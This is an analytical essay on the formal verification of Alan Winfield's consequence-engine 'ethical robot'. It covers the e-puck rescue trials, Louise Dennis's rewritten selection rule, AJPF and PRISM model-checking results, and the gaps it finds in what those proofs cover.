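# Dennis, Fisher and Winfield's formal verification of a consequence-engine ethical robot

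## Winfield's ethical robot and its trials with real robots

In 2014 Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a small wheeled robot that simulates the results of its possible actions before acting. If the simulation predicts that a "human" (played by a second robot) will fall into a hole, the robot leaves its own path to head the human off. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) asked whether anyone can be certain that the robot takes the most ethical option it has. They rewrote its decision-making component as a program that other software could check exhaustively. Louise Dennis presented the results at a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas, on 25 January 2015. In a report on the workshop, part of Verifiable Autonomy's *Research Overview*, she wrote that people there especially liked the point that an artificial intelligence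 has to behave ethically and people have to know that it does.

Dennis is a computer scientist who builds tools for proving things about programs, and Michael Fisher specialises in logic and automated verification. Both worked at the University of Liverpool at the time and are now at Manchester. Winfield is a roboticist at the University of the West of England, in Bristol. Their joint work was part of Verifiable Autonomy, a project of the universities of Liverpool, Sheffield and the West of England. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, supported the project from September 2014 to March 2019. Christian Blum, a doctoral student visiting from the Humboldt University of Berlin, programmed the robot in the first half of 2014, before the project began, with help from Wenguo Liu, a researcher in Winfield's group.

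### How the consequence engine works

The robot has what Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call an internal model, a simulation of itself and its current surroundings. A component called the consequence engine runs this simulation for each action open to the robot and predicts the outcome for every actor, meaning the robot and anyone else moving nearby.

In each cycle, a tracking system supplies the position and heading of each actor, and the engine sets up its simulation to match. The engine then simulates the robot carrying out the first action on its list while the human continues on her way, and records what happens to both of them. It repeats this for every other action on the list. An evaluator gives each outcome a severity value, which is higher for worse outcomes: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. The safety/ethical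 logic, a rule that compares these values, then picks among the actions. The engine passes the result to the robot's ordinary controller only after it has processed every action.

The consequence engine runs alongside the robot's controller, and the robot can drive without it. Engineers call such an add-on a governor. Winfield stressed in *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014) that the engine only inhibits actions with bad consequences, and the controller still drives the robot.

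Winfield and colleagues explain the rule with a thought experiment in which a robot and a human are both heading for a hole. The robot has four possible next actions, which the evaluator might score as follows.

| Robot's action | Severity for robot | Severity for human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot avoids the hole, human falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
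| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot stays safe, human falls in |

Under the rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the least unsafe outcome for the human. Here the values in the human's column are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot chooses "ahead right", which has the lowest value, and drives into the human. It ignores its own column when the human's values differ, so it accepts a 4 for itself even though two other actions would have done it no harm. With no human in the scene, it would have turned left or stood still.

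Two cases outside the table show how the rule handles ties. If the human is too far away to reach, all four actions score 10 for her. They count as "equally safe" even though none of them saves her, so the first branch applies and the robot protects itself, which seems right. But if two actions tie as the best for the human and one of them also sends the robot into the hole, the second branch outputs both, and the rule has no way to choose between them, though the version that Dennis later wrote does.

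Winfield and colleagues note that this closely matches Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. They acknowledge that an ethicist might well not accept such a robot as ethical in any formal sense, and they claim only that it is "minimally ethical".

### From the table to the arena

The real machine was an e-puck, a robot about the size of a hockey puck designed for teaching. The group called it A, after Asimov. A second e-puck, H, served as the proxy human. H drove straight ahead and used infra-red sensors to avoid obstacles, but could not detect the hole. The hole was virtual, a square 60 cm on a side in an arena of 220 by 180 cm, and the experimenters gave A the hole's location in advance.

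Much of robot A's sensing and computing took place outside its body. A Vicon motion-tracking system supplied the robots' positions, in place of A's own sensors. The simulator, an open-source program called Stage, needed more computing power than an e-puck has, so it ran on a laptop that communicated with the robot over WiFi. The laptop also ran the consequence engine and the final selection of actions. Winfield considered the simulator to be "logically" inside the robot and the experiment to be a proof of principle. That's fair for testing the idea, but it means we learn little from the trials about how well the method would work with noisier data from a robot's own sensors. The map of the arena was also fixed in advance, so A could not have responded to a hole that moved.

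The laptop's speed limited the number of actions the engine could consider. Stage ran at about 600 times real time, and the engine ran a new cycle every 0.5 seconds, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of motion per cycle. The group chose to simulate 10 seconds for each action, enough for H to travel 0.7 m and A at most 1 m, which allowed 30 actions. Each action was a point for A to drive to, on a 6-by-5 grid covering a square metre around the hole and the goal. Some points lay inside the hole.

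Thirty actions are too many to score by hand as in the table, so the implementation departs from the thought experiment. The group used potential functions, which give every point in the arena a number, like the height of a landscape in which the robot heads downhill. One function sloped towards A's goal. A second, steeper one sloped towards H, and the software switched it on only when the simulation showed H in danger. The engine used the sum of the two at each grid point as a basic score, then took into account the predicted danger to each robot. The score included no penalty for getting close to another robot, because the infra-red sensors already handled collision avoidance, so the table's 4 had no direct counterpart in the arena.

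Under the if-then rule, the human's outcome takes priority over everything else, but in a weighted sum it does so only if the second slope is steep enough. Dennis and Fisher's later proofs concern a rule, so they don't automatically apply to the software that drove the e-puck. It is also a little hard to describe the engine as purely a brake on the controller, because part of its score actively draws the robot towards the person in danger.

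### Three trials

In the first trial, A was alone. The experimenters placed the start and the goal so that the shortest route led through the hole. A went around the hole every time.

For the second trial, Winfield and colleagues added H, aimed at the hole. In the run they describe in detail, H set off 2.4 seconds after the start. By 4.0 seconds the engine had predicted that H would fall in, and A had turned to intercept it. The two met at 5.6 seconds and H veered away. A then resumed its course and reached its goal at 14.8 seconds. A rescued H in every run, though the paper does not give the number of runs.

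A rescued H by moving into its path, where H's own obstacle avoidance turned it aside. The engine assumed that H would carry on in a straight line at constant speed, which was nearly true, and restarting the simulation twice a second corrected the small errors. The perfect record therefore applies only to a proxy human that walks almost straight and always swerves to avoid the robot. A person might stop, speed up, or step around the robot and carry on towards the hole.

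By this point the group had begun to write the paper and felt that it needed more than "we built it and it works just fine", as Winfield (2014) put it in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. They added a second proxy human, H2. Both proxies started at the same distance from the hole and pointed towards it, and A had the same start and goal as before. In 33 runs, A rescued one proxy in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14.

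Winfield and colleagues found the successes more surprising than the failures, because the set-up was symmetrical and the engine had no basis for favouring H over H2. Noise broke the symmetry. The robots never started from exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, so in some runs the engine detected danger to one proxy half a second before the other, and A was already moving towards the first when the second danger was detected. After a quick first rescue, A occasionally had time for a second.

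The 14 double failures needed a different explanation, since A clearly had time to save one proxy. Winfield saw in the videos that A would start towards one proxy, then turn towards the other, and lose so much time switching that it reached neither. He called this "dithering", and later conceded to a commenter that describing the robot as changing its mind was too anthropomorphic. The switching happens because the engine keeps no record of its previous choice. It scores the actions again every half second, and a slight shift in positions may change which action scores best. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, reports the same pattern in later tests with humanoid NAO robots, where the robot set off towards one proxy and then switched to the other in three of five trials.

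Dithering makes the robot awkward to verify, because no single decision in such a run has to be wrong. Every half second, A could have picked one of the best-scored actions available, and both proxies would still have ended up in the hole. The fault lies in the sequence of actions, which a rule that compares actions one moment at a time does not cover.

The group could have programmed a tie-break but deliberately did not. They argued that such a rule needs ethical grounds, which engineers should not supply alone, and Winfield adds that they also wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma. The argument is convincing about whom to prefer, since an engineer has no special standing to rank a child above an adult. It is less convincing as a reason to leave the dithering alone, because losing both people is worse than saving an arbitrary one on almost any ethical view. One reader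 of the blog post quoted a passage from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* in which robots settle exact ties at random and stick to the result.

Winfield's group considered making the robot remember its first decision and keep to it. In *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015), a set of slides for a workshop in Vienna, they attribute the robot's indecision to its lack of memory but call this option "just as bad", without explaining why. Presumably a robot that cannot revise a choice would also continue a rescue that had become hopeless or unnecessary. Judged only by the number of rescues, though, it would probably have done better than the robot they tested, which lost both proxies in 14 of 33 runs.

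### What trials leave open

A robot that fails at random in one run out of twenty will still complete thirty runs without a failure about one time in five (0.95 to the power of 30 is roughly 0.21). More runs would reduce the uncertainty, but only for the layout tested, with the same hole, goal and speeds. A recorded path also shows what the robot did but not the options it rejected. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield wanted to know whether any rejected option was better, and when A intercepts H, an observer can't tell that from the path alone.

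Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, including Dennis and Fisher, argue in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) that testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that an autonomous robot is correct. They survey an alternative, formal verification, which means establishing by logic or exhaustive computation that a system satisfies a precisely stated property. In one form of it, model checking, software explores every possible execution of a program or model and looks for one that breaks the property. If it finds none, the property holds for every execution.

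In the table of four actions, the human's severity value for each action can be 0, 4 or 10, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 ways to fill in the human's column. A program can apply the if-then rule to all 81 and confirm that the rule never outputs an action when another would be better for the human. This is a proof, and it covers cases that nobody has staged in an arena. But it assumes that the numbers in the column are correct. If the simulator has mispredicted the human's path, the rule will pick the best action for the predicted situation, which may not be the best for the real one.

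*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) explains that model checking covers every state of a model, but that someone must first reduce the real system, from its control software to its mechanics, to a finite number of states. Fisher's solution, given in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, is to keep the part that makes the high-level decisions as small as possible and verify only that part, because proof methods scale badly. Winfield's design suited this approach because a separate component already chose between actions. According to Dennis's work log, Verifiable Autonomy's *Developing an Ethical Consequence Engine* (2014), the rewrite began on 24 September 2014, three weeks after Winfield's group presented the robot at a conference in Birmingham.

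## The selection rule rewritten and proved correct on its own

Dennis could not run her model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), on the software that drove the e-puck, because Winfield's group had written it in Python and AJPF handles only programs that run in Java. AJPF extends an older tool called Java PathFinder, which Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe as a special virtual machine (the software on which a Java program runs). An ordinary virtual machine takes a program through one execution, but Java PathFinder records each point where the execution could have gone another way and goes back to try every alternative. It checks the program itself, so nobody has to write a simplified model that might be wrong, but it runs much more slowly than an ordinary model checker.

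The e-puck's scoring would also have caused trouble for model checking, which needs a finite and preferably small number of cases. The potential functions could give a grid point almost any score. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues later gave this as a reason for dropping a numerical scoring function from a related robot, because arbitrary numbers tend to make the search infinite or at least very large. Dennis instead started from the abstract if-then rule in the 2014 paper, which needs only three severity values.

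She wrote a small language for describing consequence engines, with an interpreter in Java. An engine in this language consists of little more than a list of severity values and a precedence order, which sets whose outcomes the engine compares first (here humans before the robot). The interpreter requests a prediction for each action, adds up the severity values and discards the worse actions. According to Verifiable Autonomy's work log, the program passed its first basic tests on 29 September 2014, five days after she began.

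All of Dennis, Fisher and Winfield's proofs are about this new program. Dennis read and annotated Winfield's Python code on 2 October, but only to gain a "high level understanding of its operation", and she did not translate it.

### The rule

Write s(o) for the severity value of an outcome o. For an action a and a type of actor t, let S(a, t) be the sum of s(o) over all the outcomes that the simulation predicts for actors of type t if the robot does a. Given a set of actions X, the program keeps those with the lowest sum:

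keep(X, t) = { a in X : S(a, t) ≤ S(b, t) for every b in X }

If A is the set of all available actions, the engine selects

keep(keep(A, human), robot).

The engine first keeps the actions with the lowest total severity for humans, then narrows these to the ones with the lowest total severity for the robot. Each additional type of actor in the precedence order would add another round of filtering. If several actions remain, the robot takes the one that brings it nearest to its goal.

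Take an invented scene in which two humans are walking towards the hole and the robot has four options.

| Robot's action | Human 1 | Human 2 | Humans' total | Robot | Squares left to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Block human 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Block human 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Block human 1 and fall in | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

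The lowest total for the humans is 10, so the engine discards the option of going straight to the goal. Of the three remaining actions, it discards the one that drops the robot into the hole and selects both remaining rescues. The robot then blocks human 2, because that leaves the robot one square nearer its goal.

The robot's convenience therefore determines which of the two people falls in. Winfield's group had refused to program a choice between two people without ethical grounds, but the rewritten robot makes such a choice if the ethical comparison ends in a tie.

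Dennis's new rule also handles a case that the if-then rule does not. When the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the if-then rule outputs the actions that are safe for the robot, but there may be none. If three actions send the robot into the hole and the fourth causes a collision, the if-then rule outputs nothing, while Dennis's rule selects the collision. Her rule always selects at least one action because some action always has the lowest sum.

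The e-puck's software used a weighted sum instead. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, write that the verification involved converting the sum into logical reasoning about how severe an outcome is and who suffers it. They think Winfield's group intended the numbers to capture that kind of reasoning, and they seem right about the intention.

A weighted sum can lead a robot to the wrong action if the human's weight is too low. Suppose the robot multiplies the human's severity value by a weight w, adds its own severity value, and takes the action with the lowest total. One action lets the human collide with something and leaves the robot unharmed, for a total of 4w. Another keeps the human safe but sends the robot into the hole, for a total of 10. Under Dennis's rule, the robot takes the second action. With the weighted sum, it does so only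 if 4w is greater than 10, which requires w to be above 2.5. At w = 2, it lets the collision happen. The e-puck's software used distances and slopes instead of these simple scores, so finding the equivalent threshold would take more work. No proof about Dennis's program can show that Winfield's weights were above that threshold.

### Giving the engine beliefs

AJPF is meant for BDI agents, programs whose decisions are written in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is a statement the program stores as true, though it may be false. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the program is currently acting on. AJPF can test whether an agent holds a given belief at a given moment, and a property to be proved can combine such tests with "always" and "eventually".

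In one example from the 2013 paper by Dennis and colleagues, a robot searches for survivors in earthquake rubble. The property is that if the robot believes it has found a trapped human, it eventually either believes the human is free or intends to free them. A robot with a bad sensor could satisfy this property by wrongly concluding that the human had got out.

Fisher, Dennis and their co-authors deliberately propose to prove only that the agent never believes that something bad happens. Proving that nothing bad ever happens would require a model of the real world, and users (and perhaps even the modellers) might never notice the assumptions deep inside it. Any guarantee from the more modest proof covers the system's decisions but not their effects. Bremner and colleagues likewise argue that one can show that an agent in an unpredictable world acts for the right reasons, but not that it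 always does the right thing.

Dennis's consequence engine had no beliefs. It took in actions and passed some of them on, so AJPF had nothing to inspect. On 2 October she wrote in Verifiable Autonomy's log that it would be "really nice" to verify the engine independently of its environment, but that she would first have to give it mental states. By 6 October she had changed the engine to store the predicted outcomes of every action as beliefs, along with a belief about which actions it had selected. For the proof, these beliefs record the inputs to the choice and its result.

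### Four actions, 65,536 cases

For the test, Dennis replaced the simulator with a stand-in that offered four actions, a1 to a4, with no indication of what they were. For each action the stand-in could report any combination of four outcomes:

- the human falls into the hole;
- the robot falls into the hole;
- the human collides with something;
- the robot collides with something.

Each outcome is either present or absent, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible reports for one action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four. The stand-in picked its reports at random, but AJPF returns to each random choice and tries every option, so it checked all the combinations rather than a sample. Some are unrealistic, such as those where the human both collides with something and falls into the hole under the same action, for a total of 14. These don't weaken the proof, since a property that holds in every combination also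 holds in the realistic ones.

Dennis and colleagues then proved properties of the engine's beliefs. Two of them, numbered 7 and 8 in their paper, concern falls:

- **Human-fall property (7).** Whenever the engine selects a1 and predicts that a1 will put the human in the hole, it predicts that a2, a3 and a4 will do so too.
- **Robot-fall property (8).** Whenever the engine selects a1 and predicts that a1 will put the robot in the hole, it predicts that each of the other actions will put the human in the hole, put the robot in the hole, or make the human collide with something.

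Both properties follow from the rule in a few lines. For the human-fall property, suppose the engine selects a1, which puts the human in the hole, and that a2 would keep her out. Her total is at least 10 under a1 and at most 4 under a2, since the worst a2 can do to her is a collision. The engine would then have discarded a1, because a1 does not have the lowest total for the human. So a2 must also put her in the hole, and the same argument applies to a3 and a4.

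For the robot-fall property, suppose the engine selects a1, which puts the robot in the hole, and suppose a2 does none of the three things on the list. Then a2 leaves the human unharmed and its total for humans is 0. No total is lower, so the engine keeps a2 after the comparison for humans, and it can have kept a1 only if a1 also scored 0. The engine then compares the two actions for the robot. The total is at least 10 under a1 and at most 4 under a2, where the worst that can happen to the robot is hitting something. The engine would therefore have discarded a1, which contradicts the assumption that it selected a1.

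These arguments depend on a fall scoring higher than a collision. If both scored 4, the engine could select an action that led to the human falling into the hole even though another would have led only to a collision. The arguments do not require exactly four actions.

It made sense for Dennis to run a model checker even though a few lines of reasoning can prove the rule correct and the log records that one property took "almost 2 hours". The reasoning is about the rule, and a program can fail to follow its rule, as hers already had. On 30 September she fixed the engine because it should look for the best action for all actors even when some have priority. An engine that compared outcomes only for humans would satisfy the human-fall property but violate the robot-fall property, since nothing in its comparison would rule out an action that needlessly sent the robot into the hole. AJPF would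 catch that mistake, which a proof on paper about the intended rule would miss.

The checking time grows quickly with the number of actions, though. Checking 65,536 cases took two hours, or about nine cases a second. A fifth action would multiply the number of cases by 16 and increase the time to about 32 hours. With the e-puck's 30 actions there would be 2¹²⁰ cases, more than a 1 followed by 36 zeros. Exhaustive checking could not cover the number of options the real robot had. For longer lists of actions, one has to rely on the argument from the rule and some confidence that the program handles long lists as it handles short ones.

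A smaller gap is that the two properties mention only a1 as the selected action. Dennis's log lists the equivalent properties for the other three actions only as something to check "possibly". The rule treats all actions alike, but a program that works through a list could go wrong at the end of the list without going wrong at the start.

The robot-fall property is also weaker than the rule. Suppose the human will fall into the hole whatever the robot does, and action a1 sends the robot in after her while a2 keeps it safe. The rule selects a2. But a faulty engine that selected a1 would still satisfy both properties, because the human-fall property requires only that the human falls under every action, and her fall under a2 is one of the three outcomes that the robot-fall property allows. A complete specification would require that no other action has a lower total for the human, and that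 no action tied for the human has a lower total for the robot. Dennis and colleagues write that they proved similar theorems for the other outcomes and so verified that the engine captured the priorities they intended. That is fair for the main priorities, but properties 7 and 8 alone would not rule out this mistake.

### More than one human

The stand-in supplied outcomes for a single human. With several humans, the engine adds their severity values, and the human-fall property can fail.

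The paper does not include the following case. Three people are standing near the hole, and one of them is about to fall in. If the robot stays where it is, she falls and the other two are unharmed, for a total of 10. If it pushes into the group, she stays out of the hole but all three people get a low-speed bump, for a total of 3 × 4 = 12. The engine selects the action with the lower total, so she falls. This violates the human-fall property, which rules out selecting an action that puts a human in the hole when another action puts nobody there.

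With two people the property still holds, because two collisions score 8 in total and a fall scores 10. For the property to hold, a fall must score more than the number of humans multiplied by the score for a collision. Dennis could have made it hold for three people by scoring a fall at 13, or for 24 people by scoring it at 100. An earlier version of her engine, which compared only the worst outcome, would have accepted three collisions to avoid a fall.

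The numbers came from a setting where this problem could not arise. Winfield and colleagues proposed 10 for something fatal and 4 for a collision that was "unsafe but probably low-risk", and their if-then rule only compared two values for one human to see which was higher. Any numbers in the same order would have given the same choices. When an engine adds the numbers, their sizes also matter, and one death counts as about as bad as two and a half such collisions, which it's hard to believe anyone involved thought.

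A slightly different test would have exposed this without needing more cases. Two actions, each with a possible fall and a possible collision for three humans and the robot, give 16 yes-or-no outcomes, which again makes 65,536 combinations. AJPF would have reached the three bumps and reported that the property failed. Exhaustive checking covers every case in the set it is given, but a person still has to choose that set.

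In November 2014 Dennis and colleagues described their work as preliminary but said they had proved that the agent made "the correct selection of actions in a very abstract scenario". "Correct" has a narrow meaning here. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, her slides for a talk, Dennis supposes that the people affected by a system can approve its ethical rules in advance. What then remains to be proved, she says, is broadly that the system always picks the "least worst" option according to those rules. The AJPF proof, for one human and four actions, shows that Dennis's program applies the intended priorities to whatever predictions it receives, including false ones.

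## What was proved about a robot and two humans in a simulated grid

Before checking the engine on its own, Dennis used it to control a simulated robot with two humans nearby, in a scenario broadly similar to Winfield's third trial. This let her check what happens to the humans as well as what the engine selects. She used the model checkers AJPF and PRISM, the second of which calculates the probability of an event in a model that involves chance.

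### The grid

The robot's world is a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle square. The robot has to cross from one side to a goal on the other, and the hole lies directly between. In each time step, the robot can move in a straight line to any square. Each of the two humans has a 50% chance per time step of moving one square towards the hole, unless the robot collides with her.

Dennis and colleagues explained in 2013 that AJPF can check a robot and its surroundings together if the surroundings are also a Java program. The surroundings also had to be finite, whereas a robot in Winfield's arena can be in infinitely many positions. Even finite programs often have too many states to check. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) says that Java PathFinder reduces the work by matching states, which avoids exploring the same state twice. That helps more on a grid, where different runs often lead to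 the same arrangement of robot and humans, than in a real arena, where two runs would almost never pass through exactly the same state.

In Verifiable Autonomy's log, the goal is at (4, 2), which is column 4 and row 2, counting from 0. The other starting positions below are a reconstruction, chosen because they reproduce every probability Dennis recorded.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
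|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | Human 1 | | | | |
| Row 1 | | | | | |
| Row 2 | Robot | | Hole | | Goal |
| Row 3 | | | | | |
| Row 4 | Human 2 | | | | |

Each human is two diagonal steps from the hole. Human 1 goes through (1, 1) and human 2 through (1, 3).

Before each move, the engine simulates the robot going to each square it could reach. The simulation works out which squares the robot would cross on the way, and whether the robot would fall into the hole or hit someone. It also predicts that any human next to the hole will fall in, unless the robot would block her. It treats this fall as certain, although she has only a 50% chance of taking the next step. It cannot predict where a human is going until she has started walking, so at first nobody appears to be in danger.

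With nobody to rescue, the robot heads for the square nearest the goal that it can reach safely. Every straight line to the goal, or to a square next to the goal, touches the hole's square, so the robot goes to one of the two far corners. These are equally close to the goal, and the program always picks the same one, (4, 0) in this layout.

### What AJPF could and could not prove

AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal, whatever the humans do. It could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because in this model one of them sometimes does.

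Suppose human 2 walks at the first time step. She is then at (1, 3), next to the hole, and the robot is in the corner at (4, 0). The straight line from the robot to her passes through (3, 1) and then the hole at (2, 2). The robot could go around and reach her in two moves, but she may step into the hole during the first. No choice by the engine can guarantee her safety at this point, so we can learn little from her fall about whether the engine chooses well.

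Dennis noticed the problem on 30 September and wrote that she might adapt the scenario to avoid it. The next day she made the property more precise instead. She had the simulation signal to the robot whether each human was in danger and whether the robot had a path to that human, so that AJPF could check "whether the robot acts when it can". Dennis, Fisher and Winfield then proved the following property for human 1, and the equivalent property for human 2.

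- **Rescue property (6).** At any moment, if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, then it never afterwards believes that she has fallen into the hole.

In symbols, with B for "the robot believes":

always( (B danger(h1) and B path_to(h1)) → always not B fallen(h1) )

Dennis later stated the result slightly differently in her slides, saying that the human doesn't fall if the robot has a safe way to reach her whenever it believes she is in danger. Read strictly, this is a weaker guarantee, because it covers only runs in which the robot has a path every time it needs one. Suppose both humans walk at the first step, the robot goes to block human 1, and human 2 waits. The hole no longer separates the robot from human 2, so property 6 guarantees her rescue from then on. The version on the slide does not cover this run, because the robot had no path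 to her a moment earlier.

The slide also leaves out the robot's belief about the fall and states only that the human doesn't fall. This is harmless in the grid, where the program that moves the humans also gives the robot their positions, but a real robot's belief could be false.

AJPF proved the property for both humans, which is a little surprising. If both were in danger and the robot had a safe path to each, it could block only one, and the other might fall. This never happens in the grid, because the robot first moves to the corner, where the hole cuts it off from human 2. If the robot had stayed at (0, 2) for the first step, both humans could have ended up next to it and next to the hole. It would then have had a path to each, and the property would have failed for one of them.

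So the robot satisfies property 6 partly because it is badly placed. A robot that drove straight to a spot from which it could reach nobody would satisfy the property without rescuing anyone. The proof covers whether the robot helps when it is in a position to, and a separate property would have to cover whether it gets into such a position.

In her slides, Dennis classifies this kind of check as "scenario probing", exploring particular settings to see whether the system makes the correct choice in them. She lists it separately from checking that the decision-making works as intended in general.

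### How often human 2 falls

AJPF tries both possibilities at each of a human's steps but doesn't calculate how likely a fall is. To calculate that, Dennis exported the model to PRISM with the 50% chances attached. She ran PRISM on 30 September, changed how the engine compares outcomes, and ran PRISM again on 6 October.

| Event | Probability, 30 September | Probability, 6 October |
|---|---|---|
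| The robot reaches its goal | 1 | 1 |
| Human 1 falls | 0.125 | 0 |
| Human 2 never falls | 0.71875 | 0.71875 |
| Both humans fall | 0.0625 | 0 |

PRISM calculated a probability of 0.71875 that human 2 is never in the hole. The query in Verifiable Autonomy's log is P=? [ G (!brobothuman2hole) ], where "P=?" means "what is the probability", "G" means "always" and "!" means "not". The chance that she falls is therefore 1 − 0.71875 = 0.28125, or 9/32. The published paper instead gives 0.71875 as the probability that she falls, and explains this "high chance" by the robot's move into the far corner.

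Judging by the log, therefore, the published figure is the complement of the right one. The slip would have been easy to make, because the queries about human 1 and about both humans use "F", for "eventually", and return the probability of a fall, while the query about human 2 alone returns the probability of no fall.

The figure of 9/32 can also be reconstructed by hand from the layout above, assuming that a human stops for good once the robot has collided with her and that the run ends when the robot reaches its goal. The log supports the second assumption, since Dennis had programmed the robot's agent to stop once it achieved its goal. Human 2 can then fall in two ways.

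1. **She walks at both of the first two steps.** After the first, the robot is in the corner and the hole blocks its path to her. After the second, she is in the hole. The probability is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
2. **Human 1 draws the robot back, and human 2 sets off late.** Human 1 walks at the first step, which has a probability of 1/2, and the robot goes back to (1, 1) to block her. At the third step it leaves for (4, 1), and at the fourth it reaches the goal. Human 2 falls if she waits for two steps and then walks twice, because she arrives next to the hole just as the robot gets to the far side. That has a probability of 1/16, so the whole sequence has a probability of 1/32.

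In the second case, if human 2 sets off earlier but does not walk at both of the first two steps, the robot is still on her side of the hole and can reach her. If she sets off later, the run ends before she falls. The total is 1/4 + 1/32 = 9/32, which matches the log to the last decimal place.

The published figure of 0.71875 would be impossible in this layout, where the probability that human 2 falls is at most 0.625. Half the time, human 1 stays still at the first step. The robot then reaches its goal at the second step, and human 2 falls only if she has walked twice, which has a probability of 1/4. Even if she fell in all the other runs, the overall probability would be 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.625. The MCAPL Project, which publishes AJPF and related tools, still includes Dennis's type of consequence engine in its public code, so someone could probably resolve the discrepancy by rerunning the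 check.

If the robot ignored the humans, it would go to the corner and then to the goal, and each human would fall if she walked at both steps, which has a probability of 1/4. With the final version of the engine, human 1's chance of falling drops to 0, but human 2's rises slightly, from 8/32 to 9/32, because rescuing human 1 makes the run longer and gives human 2 more time to fall. The expected number of falls still drops from 0.5 to about 0.28.

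That comparison shows that the result depends heavily on when the run ends. In a quarter of runs, human 1 waits at the first step and walks at the second, and the robot reaches its goal just as she arrives next to the hole. The program stops there and records no fall. "Human 1 never falls" therefore means that she never falls before the robot reaches its goal, and in many of these runs she might well have fallen one step later.

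### The fault that PRISM exposed

On 30 September, human 1 fell with probability 1/8, although the robot could always have reached her in time. At that point, the engine evaluated each action by its worst outcome for any human.

If both humans walk at the first step, the robot in the corner can block human 1 but not human 2.

| Robot's action | Human 1 | Human 2 | Worst for a human | Humans' total | Robot |
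|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block human 1 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Go to the goal | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

Human 2 scores 10 under both actions, so the worst outcome for a human is 10 whatever the robot does. The engine therefore ranked the two actions equally on human safety and compared them on the robot's own safety. It selected the action that avoided a collision, so the robot drove to its goal while human 1 stood at the edge of the hole.

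The probabilities that PRISM found fit this explanation. Both humans walk at the first step with a probability of 1/4. Human 1 then falls if she walks again, which gives 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, or 0.125. Both fall if both walk again, which gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, or 0.0625.

On 1 October Dennis changed the engine to add up the outcomes for all the humans. She wrote in the log that a robot unable to save both now "at least chooses the option where one is saved". The totals are 14 and 20, so the robot blocks human 1, and in the next PRISM run her chance of falling was 0. Human 2's chance stayed the same because the robot could not help her in these cases anyway.

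A test with a single human was unlikely to reveal this fault, because the worst outcome for one person and the total for one person usually rank the actions in the same way. The fault appeared when there was a second human whom the robot could not save. The log records the more complex example as "verified" on the afternoon of 30 September, about an hour and a half before PRISM produced the 1/8. Whatever AJPF had checked by then evidently did not rule out leaving a reachable human to fall. The change to sums also created a problem in larger groups, where several minor collisions can outweigh one fall.

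### Why the grid results differ from the real trials

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities are very different from Winfield's results. They attribute this mainly to the crude environment, in which the robot can reach any point in one time step, and also to how the humans behave. Correcting human 2's probability does not remove the difference.

The closest match to Winfield's third trial is a run in which both humans start walking at the first step. In the reconstruction, the repaired engine always saves human 1 and has a 50% chance of also saving human 2, who otherwise falls before the robot can reach her. By contrast, Winfield's robot A lost both humans in 14 of its 33 runs.

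Those failures involved dithering, which cannot occur in the grid. When the simulated robot chooses to block human 1, it finishes doing so by the end of the time step, so it cannot turn around halfway, whereas a real robot has many chances to. In one failed run that Winfield and colleagues show in snapshots, A had detected danger to both proxies by 5.7 seconds and had missed its chance to save either by 10.5 seconds. With a new cycle every half second, the engine made nine or ten choices in that time. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (Blum, Winfield and Hafner, 2018) describes a later robot that used a consequence engine to get through a corridor full of moving robots and could likewise change its action several times between grid points.

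But switching alone doesn't fully explain why A lost both proxies. Suppose a robot followed Dennis's rule with exact predictions that looked far enough ahead. If some action would save one proxy, then half a second into that action, continuing it would still save her. The rule would let the robot switch only to another action with an equally low total, which would also save at least one proxy. The robot could switch back and forth for a while, but once only one rescue was still possible, it would complete that rescue.

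Losing both therefore requires some error as well, though a small one may be enough. Suppose the simulation predicts the robot's arrival 0.3 seconds too early. This makes no difference if the robot has two seconds to spare, but if it has used them up by switching back and forth, it arrives too late. The e-puck's scoring may also have contributed, since it rewarded A for moving towards a proxy in danger rather than for reaching it in time.

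The 14 failed rescues are thus compatible with a rule that always chooses correctly given the robot's predictions. To find such failures by model checking, Dennis would have needed to model a robot that takes several time steps to reach a human and a simulation whose predictions can be slightly wrong. She would also have needed to check a property of the whole run, for example that if the robot can save at least one human when it first detects the danger, at least one survives.

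## The limits the authors named, and later attempts to overcome them

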